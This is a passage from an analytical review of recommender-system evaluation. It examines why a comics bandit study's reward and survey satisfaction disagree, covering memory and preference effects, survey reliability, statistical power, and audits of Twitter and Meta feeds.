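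That last result matters for recommenders because a recommendation is roughly an assignment presented as being in the user's interest. The comics survey called the sequence "recommendations", and readers who believed this may have remembered their strips as a better match than they were. This could have raised hindsight satisfaction in every group, including CYCLE, where the sequence didn't depend on the reader at all. Choice-supportive memory therefore doesn't clearly predict that choosers will be more satisfied than people who trust their recommender.

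It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to comics. Lind and colleagues find solid support for only one kind of error, in which people attach a feature to the wrong option, and mainly in recognition tests. They left out studies of purely aesthetic choices, and picking a comic is close to that kind of choice. The comics readers also never saw the strips they passed over, so they had few features to mix up. They had little reason to defend their choices either, since picking a dull strip is far less embarrassing than acting selfishly. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* reports that people who freely broke their own standards remembered being more generous than they had been, while people forced into the same decisions did not.

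The data that Liu and colleagues released could be used to check directly whether the Self-selected readers were defending their choices. If they were, they should have misremembered low ratings as high ones more often than other readers did. Their memory for their own ratings was about average, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether they remembered ratings as too high or too low.

Choosing might change what people like as well as what they remember. In the classic experiment, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's tends to fall. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, discuss a serious flaw in this design that Chen and Risen identified. Suppose someone rates two posters 6, but her true ratings would be 6.4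 and 5.6. She will probably choose the one she likes more, and her second ratings will probably be closer to her true ones. The ratings then move apart even though choosing didn't change her tastes.

Experiments that avoid the flaw still find an effect. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 of them, with 2,191 participants in all, and found that choosing shifted preferences by 0.4 standard deviations on average. The change may also last. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, people rated holiday destinations higher after choosing them, and still did so three years later, but not when a computer had told them what to choose.

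Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found no such effect with money at stake. They offered people a target lottery alongside another that was randomly set to be obviously better or obviously worse, so nearly everyone should have taken or rejected the target for reasons unrelated to taste. People then chose between the target and a new lottery, and they picked the target almost equally often whether they had taken or rejected it before. But the first choice involved no trade-off, so people had nothing to justify. Preferences about comics, like those about holidays, can also be vaguer than preferences about lotteries with stated odds.

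Even if choosing a series did make readers like it more, they would presumably also have rated its next strip higher. The effect would then raise both reward and hindsight satisfaction, so it can't by itself explain why the two disagree.

The final question also meant something different to the Self-selected readers, who were in effect judging their own choices. Yet 14 of the 74 answered no. Perhaps none of the five series suited them, or the individual strips disappointed them, since they could choose only the series. A fairer comparison would show each chooser's sequence to a second reader with similar tastes and ask both a neutral question, such as how good the session was.

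### Satisfied readers who chose nothing

The ε-greedy group's result is the hardest for this view to explain. Its readers picked nothing, yet 80.49% of them endorsed their sequence, and one more endorsement would have put the group ahead of the Self-selected readers. Readers in the other bandit groups also rated their strips but were less satisfied, so a sense of control from rating would not by itself explain the ε-greedy result.

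With 41 readers, the ε-greedy result may be luck. Still, it shows that people can be happy with a sequence that includes random picks they never asked for, though it leaves open how many such picks they will tolerate.

Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, asked over 600 people to find a film they would like to watch. A panel of five recommendations adapted as people added films to a shortlist. In six conditions, the researchers filled zero to five of the slots with random films, to find out how much harm exploration could do at worst.

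According to Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, an article by the same researchers, one or two random films made no significant difference to how relevant, helpful or transparent people found the recommendations. Past that fairly sharp threshold, people found the recommendations clearly worse and interacted with them much less, so the system would also have learned less.

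The film study had roughly a hundred people per condition, so it could have missed a small harm from one or two random films. People could also skip films that didn't appeal to them, which the comics readers could not do. Even so, ε-greedy's random picks took up only about 9% of a session, well below the 40% (two slots in five) that film users tolerated. Four-fifths of the strips CYCLE showed were from outside each reader's favourite series, and most of its readers were still satisfied.

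Tolerance also varies between people. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* reports that users with short histories reach their limit sooner. This is inconvenient for designers because a recommender most needs data about new users.

### Telling users which items are experiments

Recommenders usually hide exploratory items among the genuine recommendations. In *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Kim (2021) tested labelling them instead. Mechanical Turk workers used two interfaces in random order, choosing a film to watch with each. One interface had two lists of recommendations in which 40% of the films were random. The other had a list of genuine recommendations and a separate panel called "Random movies". Kim kept 94 of the 117 participants after removing unreliable responses.

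| Measure | Labelled | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Actions on exploratory films | 1.71 | 0.97 |
| Actions on recommended films | 3.88 | 3.78 |
| Felt in control of telling the system what they wanted (0–4) | 3.31 | 3.05 |
| Could steer the recommendations (0–4) | 3.21 | 2.99 |
| Trusted the system (0–4) | 3.17 | 2.94 |
| Satisfied overall (0–4) | 3.30 | 3.01 |
| Would watch the film they chose (0–4) | 3.65 | 3.60 |

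The differences in actions on recommended films and in willingness to watch the chosen film could easily be due to chance. The other differences were significant at the usual level, though Kim asked 16 questions and reports no correction for multiple tests.

Participants steered both interfaces by editing a shortlist, yet they felt more in control when the random films were separate, probably because the recommendations then responded visibly to the shortlist. Several people complained that the mixed lists looked random. But Kim added the label, changed the layout and removed the random films from the main list all at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of being honest with users. A separate panel with a vaguer name, such as "More films", would have helped isolate it.

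People liked the system better without liking their chosen film any more, which seems to fit the fourth view. But Kim had excluded everyone who gave the chosen film a score of 2 or lower, which left little room for film scores to differ between the two interfaces.

### How far ahead a user must plan to steer

Users can also have some control by refusing what an algorithm offers. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* shows when refusing benefits them if the algorithm maximizes engagement. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. Here the reflective self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self determines how long she stays with it.

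Suppose a user wants calm music while she works, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer is worth 8, but the singer keeps her listening for ten songs and calm music for only five. Most other users would rather hear the singer. If she accepts whatever the algorithm plays, nothing will lead it to play anything calm.

In the model, users who prefer the singer never refuse him. A single refusal therefore tells the algorithm that she is different, and it plays calm music from then on. Refusing gives her nothing now and 10 at every later step, while accepting gives her 8 every time. Over n steps, refusing is better if

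10(n − 1) > 8n

which means that n must be more than 5. In general, if r_b is the value of the item she really wants and r_a the value of the tempting one, she must plan more than

r_b / (r_b − r_a)

steps ahead. The paper uses a discount factor γ, the weight she puts on the next step relative to the current one, and defines her horizon as 1/(1 − γ), which gives the same threshold. If her horizon is shorter, she accepts the singer every time and loses 2 at each step for as long as she uses the service. She escapes the problem only if users like her are common enough. The algorithm then expects refusals and starts with calm music, so she gives up nothing.

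If she can also press a button to signal disinterest, she no longer has to refuse the singer outright, because pressing it identifies her. The effort of pressing it lowers her payoff by 1. She must still accept him less than half the time, because his sessions are twice as long and the algorithm would otherwise keep playing him. Accepting him just under half the time brings her about 4, or 3 after subtracting the effort, instead of nothing. The condition becomes 3 + 10(n − 1) > 8n, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

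| Value of the singer | Horizon needed, no button | Horizon needed, with button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 6.5 |

She needs the most foresight to steer when the two kinds of music are almost equally good, which is also when giving in loses her the least at each step.

The model assumes that users know what every item is worth to them, and that the algorithm already has accurate information about how each type of user behaves. Real users often can't tell whether a skip has any effect. The model also treats control only as a way to get better items, so it supports offering a "not interested" button but not the claim that choosing is valuable in itself.

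Steering could still make reward and hindsight satisfaction disagree. The comics readers could not refuse a strip, but they could have rated a tolerable one 1 to stop seeing its series. That rating would lower the cumulative reward but might improve the rest of the session, and in the data it would be indistinguishable from honest dislike.

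## Fifth view: the survey is the weaker measure

On the fifth view, the disagreement between reward and hindsight satisfaction may not need the explanations that the first four views offer. Hindsight satisfaction depends on one yes-or-no answer from each reader, in groups of about forty, so the disagreement in the comics study could be due to chance or to the way people answer questions of that kind.

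### How much of the gap could be chance

Liu and colleagues used permutation tests to compare hindsight satisfaction in each condition with that in the Self-selected group, and only REPEAT was significantly lower. For UCB, which they use to illustrate the gap, the p-value was 0.15. They conclude that they can't rule out that the other five conditions satisfy people as well as free choice does, and that more data might help.

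The paper prints intervals with the opposite sign to the differences. For example, it gives UCB's difference as −6.08 points, with an interval from −9.53 to 22.64. The intervals make sense if they come from subtracting in the other direction, so I reversed them in the table. I calculated the last column from the published counts.

| Compared with Self-selected | Difference (points) | 95% interval, sign corrected | Printed p-value | Two-sided exact p-value |
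|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | −0.6 | −16.0 to 14.3 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| CYCLE | −3.6 | −19.4 to 11.8 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Explore-then-commit | −4.2 | −20.8 to 11.5 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| UCB | −6.1 | −22.6 to 9.5 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Thompson sampling | −8.4 | −24.3 to 7.1 | 0.095 | 0.36 |
| REPEAT | −17.9 | −35.3 to −0.6 | < 0.01 | 0.06 |

The exact values are higher than the printed ones for two reasons. The printed values fit a one-sided test, which counts only the shuffles in which the Self-selected group did better, and they seem to leave out shuffles that produce exactly the observed gap, which happens about 14% of the time for UCB. Counting those ties raises UCB's p-value from about 0.15 to 0.30, and counting equally unlikely gaps in the other direction raises it to 0.48. REPEAT's exact p-value is above the usual 0.05 level even before correcting for six comparisons. The approximate test mentioned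 under the fourth view gave 0.04, but the exact test is more reliable for groups this small.

UCB's lead in reward over the Self-selected group is no more certain. It is 4.34 points over fifty comics, or 0.09 points per comic. The spread of readers' totals implies a standard deviation of about 55 points, so the lead has a standard error of about 11 points.

A standard formula shows how large a study would need to be to detect the difference in hindsight satisfaction. If p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of satisfied people in two groups of equal size, the number needed in each group is

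n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is called its power. In the comics study, 60 of 74 Self-selected readers said yes, compared with 30 of 40 UCB readers. With those shares, n is about 720 readers per group. The actual groups had about an 11% chance of detecting a difference that small. A similar calculation for the difference in reward gives about 2,500 readers per group.

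Comparing all seven groups leads to the same conclusion. If every condition satisfied people equally well, chance would still produce differences in hindsight satisfaction at least this large about half the time. A rougher estimate gives the same result for reward. The two rankings could therefore be mostly random, and two random rankings would usually disagree.

### What the question measured

A larger sample would not fix the problems with the question. The question was about fit rather than enjoyment, and readers answered it after up to half an hour of paid work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely read fifty comics in one sitting and that boredom may have affected the results. A tired reader might say no because she wanted the session to end, even if the choice of comics suited her.

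*A pragmatic procedure to support the user-centric evaluation of recommender systems* (Knijnenburg, Willemsen and Kobsa, 2011) advises against measuring an untested concept with a single question, because users may interpret the question differently. One comics reader might take "captured your preferences" to mean that the system had worked out her tastes, and another that the sequence included things she liked. CYCLE didn't respond to ratings, so the first reader should answer no, but the second could easily answer yes.

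There is some evidence that satisfaction differs from fit, meaning people's sense that the items matched their interests. For *A User-Centric Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems*, Pu, Chen and Hu surveyed 239 people in 2010 about a recommender they had used, most often Amazon's, and modeled how the answers depended on one another. In the model, a rise of one standard deviation in fit raises perceived usefulness by 0.57 standard deviations, and the same rise in usefulness raises overall satisfaction by 0.50. Multiplying these gives fit an effect of about 0.29 on satisfaction. A sense of control has an effect of about 0.24, found by adding up its corresponding paths.

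So a good match seems to be only one part of satisfaction, and control may matter almost as much. But everyone answered all the questions at the same time, so the survey can't show which opinion came first. People who already liked a site may have given it credit for matching their interests.

Knijnenburg and colleagues' procedure, however, treats liking the items and finding that they fit one's preferences as two signs of a single concept, perceived recommendation quality. If comics readers didn't separate the two either, the wording of the final question matters less than it seems.

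### Ways to get a misleading yes

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a question regardless of its content. In the comics study, 240 of the 316 readers (76%) said yes, and CYCLE's readers did so about as often as the rest. Acquiescence could be one reason.

Suppose half of all readers would say yes to any sequence. The Self-selected group's 81% would then mean that 62% of the other half were satisfied, and UCB's 75% would mean 50%. A real difference of 12 points would show up as 6, and detecting that difference would take about 720 people per group instead of 260. If acquiescence is equally common in every group, it shrinks the differences between groups without changing their order. It could help explain why the groups look so similar, but not why the two rankings disagree.

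Careless agreement may be uncommon in longer surveys. Pu and colleagues looked for respondents who gave the same answer throughout, or contradicted themselves on reversed questions, and found only one. However, agreeing with any of the 32 questions they kept favours the recommender, so someone who tends to agree will make any system look good.

Later questionnaires can inherit this problem. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) adapts Pu and colleagues' questions to a system that filters unwanted posts. The questionnaire's statements about accuracy and about detecting violations in images are all worded in the system's favor.

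Demand effects occur when people give the answer they think the researchers want. The comics workers had some reason to please them, since they needed a high approval rate to take part in studies like this one, but nothing suggests that their pay depended on the final answer.

What researchers tell participants can influence their survey answers. Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues ran a 20-day trial of a video-clip site in Germany (*Explaining the user experience of recommender systems*, 2012). Participants who were told that the site used their ratings to improve its recommendations reported more concern about privacy than those who were told nothing. Oddly, telling people that the site used all their behaviour had no such effect.

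Another trial in the same paper suggests that people don't just say what researchers hope to hear. The participants were 43 colleagues and partners of the research centre, who presumably wished the project well. The researchers told all of them that rating clips would change their recommendations, but 25 of them got another random batch. The other 18 got personalised recommendations and judged the quality to be significantly higher. Demand effects therefore don't always hide a large difference between systems, at least when researchers ask several questions about it.

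Recall error is a more obvious problem in the comics study, where readers remembered poorly how they had rated individual strips. To refresh people's memory, Pu and colleagues asked them to write down at least one recommendation they had received before they answered the survey. Showing comics readers small pictures of all fifty strips would help them remember more, but it might also change their answers, since they would be judging the pictures as well as the session they remembered.

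Attention checks improve the quality of answers but can bias the sample. Bored readers are more likely to miss how many characters are in a strip, so the checks may remove more of the people who disliked the sequence. In the comics study, the checks removed 44 of the 360 people who finished. If they removed the same share from each group, about ten Self-selected readers and five or six UCB readers are missing. In the extreme case where all ten Self-selected readers would have said no and five UCB readers would have said yes, UCB would lead by 78% to 71%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but this few missing answers could reverse the six-point difference.

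Other studies have removed larger shares. In the German trial, Knijnenburg and colleagues dropped every questionnaire from a session with fewer than 12 clicks, leaving 258 of 430. Some of the dropped sessions may have been short because people disliked what they saw.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) shows a more deliberate kind of selection. Of the 48 young social media users who started its survey, the researchers screened out 14, including four who showed no gap between the news they said they wanted and the news they consumed. That makes sense for interviews about the gap, but the resulting sample can't show how common the gap is.

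### A better survey at the end

A graded scale would help most for the least effort, because it would separate delighted readers from barely satisfied ones. Asking several questions about the same thing would help further, because averaging the answers partly cancels out the quirks of each question.

The benefit depends on how closely answers to the different questions agree. Researchers usually measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as the answers agree more. If r is the reliability of one question (the share of the variation in its answers that reflects the opinion it is meant to measure), the reliability of an average of k similar questions is

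k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Pu and colleagues report an alpha of 0.677 for their three questions about usefulness, which implies an r of about 0.41. The next table applies these figures to the comics study, assuming that opinions follow a bell curve, that readers say yes when their opinion is above some point on it, and that the gap between UCB and the Self-selected group is real.

| Final question | Reliability | Readers needed per group |
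|---|---|---|
| One question, yes or no | – | about 720 |
| One question, graded scale | 0.41 | about 370 |
| Average of three graded questions | 0.68 | about 220 |
| Average of seven graded questions | 0.83 | about 180 |

Going from one question to three reduces the number of readers needed far more than going from three to seven. These estimates are rough because the reliability figure comes from a survey about shopping and entertainment sites, and comics readers might answer more or less consistently.

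Existing questionnaires are good starting points but need some additions. The full version of Pu and colleagues' questionnaire has 32 questions on 15 concepts, but only one each on how well items match a user's interests and on overall satisfaction, the two concepts that matter most here. In their 2012 paper, Knijnenburg and colleagues say they typically write at least seven statements for each concept, some positive and some negative, with answers on a five- or seven-point scale. They then use factor analysis, a method for finding which questions people answer in similar ways, to drop statements that don't fit the concept.

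Knijnenburg and colleagues removed 12 of the 47 items in the German trial's questionnaire during analysis. They had also meant to measure fun separately from how effective people found the system, but participants' answers didn't distinguish the two. Researchers who asked only one question about each would have had no good way to discover this.

The comics study needs separate questions for enjoyment, fit and control. The first statement in each row below adapts ideas from the two groups' questionnaires. I wrote the reversed statements, and they would need testing.

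| Topic | Statement | Reversed statement |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | I liked the comics I saw. | Many of the comics were a chore to read. |
| Fit | The comics suited my tastes. | The comics could have been picked for anyone. |
| Control | I could influence which comics came next. | My ratings made no difference to what I saw. |

A reader who agrees with both statements in a row is probably agreeing out of habit or not paying attention. The control questions are also a useful check, because ratings had no effect in CYCLE and REPEAT. If most readers in those groups still felt they could influence the sequence, similar answers from the bandit groups wouldn't mean much.

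High reliability alone doesn't show that a questionnaire works. *Multi-view Attention Fusion of Heterogeneous Hypergraph with Dynamic Behavioral Profiling* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.902 for 15 items based on Pu and colleagues' model, covering topics from recommendation quality to overall satisfaction. If all the items were worded positively, people who agree with everything would also raise alpha.

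Comparing survey answers with evidence from outside the survey helps. The Chinese video study *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* finds that answers to its single satisfaction question correlate strongly with viewers' later behaviour. This is reassuring, but if behaviour misrepresents value, as the first view claims, the answers could correlate with it because they misrepresent value in the same way. For comics, researchers could offer readers a second, optional session and see whether those who answered yes in the survey were more likely to accept.

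### Comparing two sequences within one person

Much of the noise in the reward comes from some readers rating generously and others harshly. If each person tries two algorithms, researchers can largely remove this noise by comparing that person's answers with each other.

Detecting UCB's 4.34-point lead in reward would take about 5,000 people if each tried one condition, but only about 500 if each tried both and the two totals had a correlation of 0.8. The 0.8 is an assumption, and each person trying both conditions would have to read a hundred strips.

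In 2011, Knijnenburg and colleagues preferred to give each person only one version, because using one system often affects how people judge the next. With comics, someone tired of political cartoons after the first sequence might enjoy the second less. But in the German trial, published in 2012, participants switched algorithms after each questionnaire. They knew about the switch but not which algorithm they were getting.

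I would do the same for comics, with the two sessions a week apart, in random order, and with different strips in each. Researchers could then analyse the first session separately. If its results differed sharply from the second's, spill-over would be a likely cause.

The researchers should also publish their main comparison, planned analysis and sample size before collecting data, a practice called pre-registration. With seven conditions, researchers can easily find a striking difference after seeing the results. Testing fewer conditions would also help, but not enough by itself. If Liu and colleagues had split all 316 readers into two equal groups, they would still have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the six-point difference.

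Rules of thumb can make small studies look adequate. In their 2011 procedure, Knijnenburg and colleagues suggest at least 20 users per condition. With 20 users in each of two groups, a study has 80% power only for differences of at least about 0.9 standard deviations. In the German trial, the choice of algorithm explained 0.9% of the variation in perceived recommendation quality, which corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. The gap between UCB and the Self-selected group is about the same size on that scale. The gap could therefore quite plausibly be real, but the comics study was far too small to confirm it.

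### Getting people to answer

A long, careful survey is useful only if people complete it. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe their difficulties with POPROX, a research platform that has sent subscribers personalised newsletters of Associated Press stories since January 2025. The subscribers have agreed to take part in research but are not paid.

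POPROX sends its readers a short survey every week. The topics rotate over five weeks, covering how readers see the recommendations, what their experience was like and whether the newsletter met their needs. The fifth week is for questions about the readers. To keep the surveys short, Higley and colleagues measure each concept with a single question from an established scale. Even so, they report very low engagement and are considering whether to offer an incentive.

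Knijnenburg is one of the paper's four authors, so the team probably knew the weaknesses of single questions when it chose to use them. A platform has to balance precise answers from a few people against rougher answers from more. If only the keenest readers respond, adding questions won't make the results representative.

The comics study avoided low response by paying people who finished, but its hired readers might never have chosen to read fifty comics. Real subscribers have more reason to care about their recommendations, but they can ignore the survey. One compromise would be to pay a random sample of ordinary users to complete a longer questionnaire, and to try hard to reach everyone in the sample. Two hundred answers from most of a random sample would often be more useful than two thousand from a small, self-selected minority.

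Higley and colleagues still consider surveys essential. Many newsletter readers look at the headlines without clicking on anything, so their behaviour may not show whether they are satisfied. Surveys can also cover slower effects, such as whether a recommender helps someone develop new interests. Higley and colleagues found little or no published research on how long a change to a recommender takes to affect people's experience, or how long the effect lasts. A single survey at the end of a half-hour session can't measure either.

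### Why weak evidence of a gap is not evidence of agreement

The study doesn't show convincingly that reward and satisfaction disagree, but it doesn't show that they agree either, so it isn't clearly good news for someone who wants to keep maximising reward. The corrected interval for UCB runs from 23 points less satisfying than free choice to 10 points more satisfying, and most designers would care about a difference of either size.

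Explore-then-commit and UCB together collected an average of 14 points more per reader than Thompson sampling and ε-greedy. Of their readers, 75.9% endorsed the sequence, compared with 76.5% for the other two bandits. The 95% interval for that difference extends about 13 percentage points either way, so higher reward could have substantially raised hindsight satisfaction, substantially lowered it, or made no difference. To show that the two measures agree, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a disagreement they could tolerate, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

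Studies of other recommenders suggest that agreement between performance measures and users' opinions varies. *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) reviews systems that make suggestions through dialogue. In one film study, users' preferences had a correlation of only 0.26 with ranking accuracy. In another, the relevance of individual turns had a correlation of 0.61 with satisfaction.

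Noisy questions make correlations look weaker than they are. With a reliability of 0.41, even a perfect correlation would show up as only 0.64, assuming no error in the other measure. The correlation of 0.61 could then reflect almost complete agreement, but the 0.26 would rise to only about 0.4. Poor measurement might therefore explain much of the disagreement in one study but leave a lot unexplained in the other. Neither study used the comics researchers' question, so these figures are only a rough guide.

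A survey is not always weaker than behavioural data, either. In their 2011 paper, Knijnenburg and colleagues say they have often found behaviour less robust and harder to interpret than questionnaire answers. In their trial with 43 colleagues and partners, people who clicked on fewer clips and spent less time watching rated the system as more effective, apparently because they had less need to browse. A designer with only the viewing times could easily have concluded that the system was less effective for these people.

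Comparing individual readers might still reveal more in the comics data. With 316 people, a study has 80% power to detect a correlation as weak as about 0.16 between a reader's total reward and her final answer. But readers who give generous ratings may also tend to say yes, whatever the algorithm does. That habit could produce a positive correlation, so finding one would not show that an algorithm which collects more reward leaves its users more satisfied.

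## Whether survey answers add to what behaviour shows

Surveys should give a platform information that its logs don't if behaviour misrepresents what people value, but they should add little if the answers are mostly noise. The comics study can't settle this, but researchers studying Twitter and researchers at Meta have since compared what people do with what they say, using much larger samples.

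### Ten tweets from each timeline

In early 2023, Twitter offered one timeline that ranked tweets mainly by predicted engagement and another that showed the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two for the same people in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (2023; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2025).

The 806 participants used Twitter at least a few times a week. Many took part more than once, so the researchers had 1,730 sets of answers. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each participant's engagement-ranked timeline while hiding them, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, with both timelines shuffled together, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it when they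 used Twitter.

| Wanted tweets like this | All tweets, latest first | All tweets, engagement-ranked | Political, latest first | Political, engagement-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 62.6% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| No | 13.4% | 13.3% | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Milli and colleagues scored a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, then averaged each person's answers. Engagement ranking scored 0.06 standard deviations higher over all tweets (p = 0.02) but 0.18 lower for political tweets (p = 0.005). The standard deviation of people's averages was about 0.35 points, so these differences were only about 0.02 and 0.07 points on a scale from −1 to 1.

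Engagement and stated preference agreed weakly overall but disagreed about political tweets, perhaps because of the kind of political tweet the ranking favoured. Of the political tweets in the engagement-ranked timelines, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological ones. Across all tweets, the ranking also favoured attacks on the opposing political side, by 0.24 standard deviations. However, its tweets made people feel slightly happier on average as well as angrier.

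Behaviour favoured the ranked timeline much more clearly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a long-running Twitter experiment in which users with a chronological timeline saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with the ranked one.

The two results can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose someone sees 100 tweets on the chronological timeline, 63 that she wants and 13 that she doesn't. If the shares in the table hold for everything people see, the ranked timeline would show her 161 tweets, about 104 that she wants and 21 that she doesn't. The share of tweets she wants is hardly higher, but the number is much higher. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content, whether she is better off depends on what she would otherwise have done with the time, which neither result measures.

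Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline from stated preferences by picking the ten tweets each person most wanted from the twenty or so in the survey. This timeline contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement-ranked one. But most of the reduction came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents remained about as common. So people's stated preferences were not simply more public-spirited than their clicks. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, though, the simulation could not offer many civil posts from the other side.

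The difference between engagement and stated opinion does not show which is the better measure of value. People may say they don't want angry political tweets because they regret reading them, or because wanting them sounds bad. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the feeds of 715 US users after Twitter became X. They call engagement at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold, and link the feed's mismatch with those values to tensions within engagement itself.

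### A week on each timeline

In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied Twitter under conditions closer to ordinary use than a survey that asks people to rate single tweets. They recruited 243 people in late 2023 and recorded the tweets that loaded in participants' desktop browsers for three weeks. In the first week, participants used the site as usual. In the second, a browser extension restricted their homepage to either the algorithmic or the chronological timeline, chosen at random, and in the third it switched them to the other.

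People loaded 709 more tweets in the algorithmic week than in the chronological week. That increase is more than half of the 1,306 tweets they had loaded on average in the first week. They also liked, commented on or retweeted about 20 more tweets. After each week, they rated their experience of the platform from 1 to 5.

| Week | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Free to use either timeline | 3.38 |
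| Chronological only | 3.23 |
| Algorithmic only | 3.21 |

The last two averages did not differ significantly. Wang and colleagues don't report an interval for the difference, but their test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.06. The 95% interval for the effect of the algorithmic timeline, relative to the chronological one, would then be about −0.14 to 0.10 points. The evidence that an algorithm can greatly increase the quantity it is built to raise without a matching rise in people's overall verdict is much stronger here than in the comics study.

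The result still needs careful interpretation. Changing the homepage altered only part of people's experience, because two-thirds of the tweets they saw in the first week came from elsewhere on the site, such as profile pages. The satisfaction question was also broad, and answers could have reflected opinions about the company that no timeline would change.

Wang and colleagues suggest that satisfaction fell in the last two weeks because people disliked losing the choice between timelines. In the first week, when they could choose, 43% used both. This explanation fits the view that people rate a sequence more highly when they have some control over it, but the week with a choice always came first, so annoyance with the study could also explain the drop.

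The two audits seem to disagree about political content. Milli and colleagues found that engagement ranking favoured partisan tweets, while Wang and colleagues found that the algorithmic timeline linked to less extreme news sources, and to sources less in line with the user's own politics. But Wang and colleagues scored the publisher behind each news link, not the tweet. Fewer than one tweet in fifty had such a link, and they did not score the rest, however angry. The recommender may also have changed between February and the end of the year.

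The audits agree that engagement ranking can show people more political tweets from the other side. In the earlier study, it doubled the right-leaning share of political tweets shown to left-leaning users, from 8% to 16%. The same timeline can also show people more anger.

### Three questions about one video

Neither audit tested whether a platform that already has data on someone's behaviour learns anything more from their survey answers. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, tested this on a large video feed. All eight researchers work for Meta, which has an interest in the result, and they have not released the data or code.

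They compared three survey questions, each with five possible answers. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they collected responses in 18 countries.

| Name | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retentive relevance | How likely are you to return to the platform to view more posts like this? | 63,708 |
| Interest matching | To what extent does this video match your interests? | 58,872 |
| Worth your time | Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 |

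The app showed a question straight after randomly chosen videos, whether or not the person had watched them, so that the survey would also cover videos people skip. Users could ignore the question.

Those who answered might differ from those who didn't, so Bakhshi and colleagues weighted the answers. They estimated each person's chance of responding from age, region, activity and time on the platform, then gave more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to respond. If one age group answered half as often as another, for instance, each of its answers would count about twice as much. Weighting cannot correct for differences that the platform doesn't record, such as annoyance at a video that leads people to dismiss the survey.

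Answers to the return question correlated at 0.63 with answers to "worth your time" and at 0.58 with answers about interest. These correlations compare each user's average answers within a type of content. The width of the printed intervals suggests that they are based on only a few thousand pairs of averages, presumably because few people had answered more than one question about similar videos.

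The relationship also varied by type of video. For learning, motivation and do-it-yourself videos, the return question was closer to "worth your time" (0.69) than to interest (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, it was closer to interest (0.65) than to "worth your time" (0.51). People may go back to a repair video because it was useful and to a fashion video because they like fashion, so a single question about satisfaction could miss part of why they return.

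Bakhshi and colleagues compared the answers with behaviour using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are unrelated. It was below 0.15 between answers to the return question and each engagement signal, such as likes or watch time. They concluded that the question captures something largely separate from those signals.

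That conclusion is stronger than the number supports. If two quantities follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, their mutual information in natural units is

−½ · ln(1 − ρ²)

A value of 0.15 would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.5, a moderate overlap. Bakhshi and colleagues don't state their units, and survey answers don't follow a bell curve, so this is only a guide. Mutual information with one signal at a time is also weak evidence of how well all the signals together could predict the answer.

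### Predicting who comes back tomorrow

A better test is whether the answers improve a prediction that already uses behaviour. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict whether each person would return the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. The model used 28 days of past engagement, same-day activity, the person's reaction to the video, its topic, and some background information. They then added the answer to one survey question and measured the improvement on people outside the training data.

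In the table, accuracy is the share of predictions that were correct. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random person who returned higher than a random person who didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. "Low-signal" users have little past engagement.

| Information used | Accuracy | AUC | Accuracy, low-signal users | AUC, low-signal users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
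| With the return question | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| With interest matching | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Adding the return question cut wrong predictions from 22 in 100 to 17, a large gain from one answer about one video. The other two questions made no significant difference.

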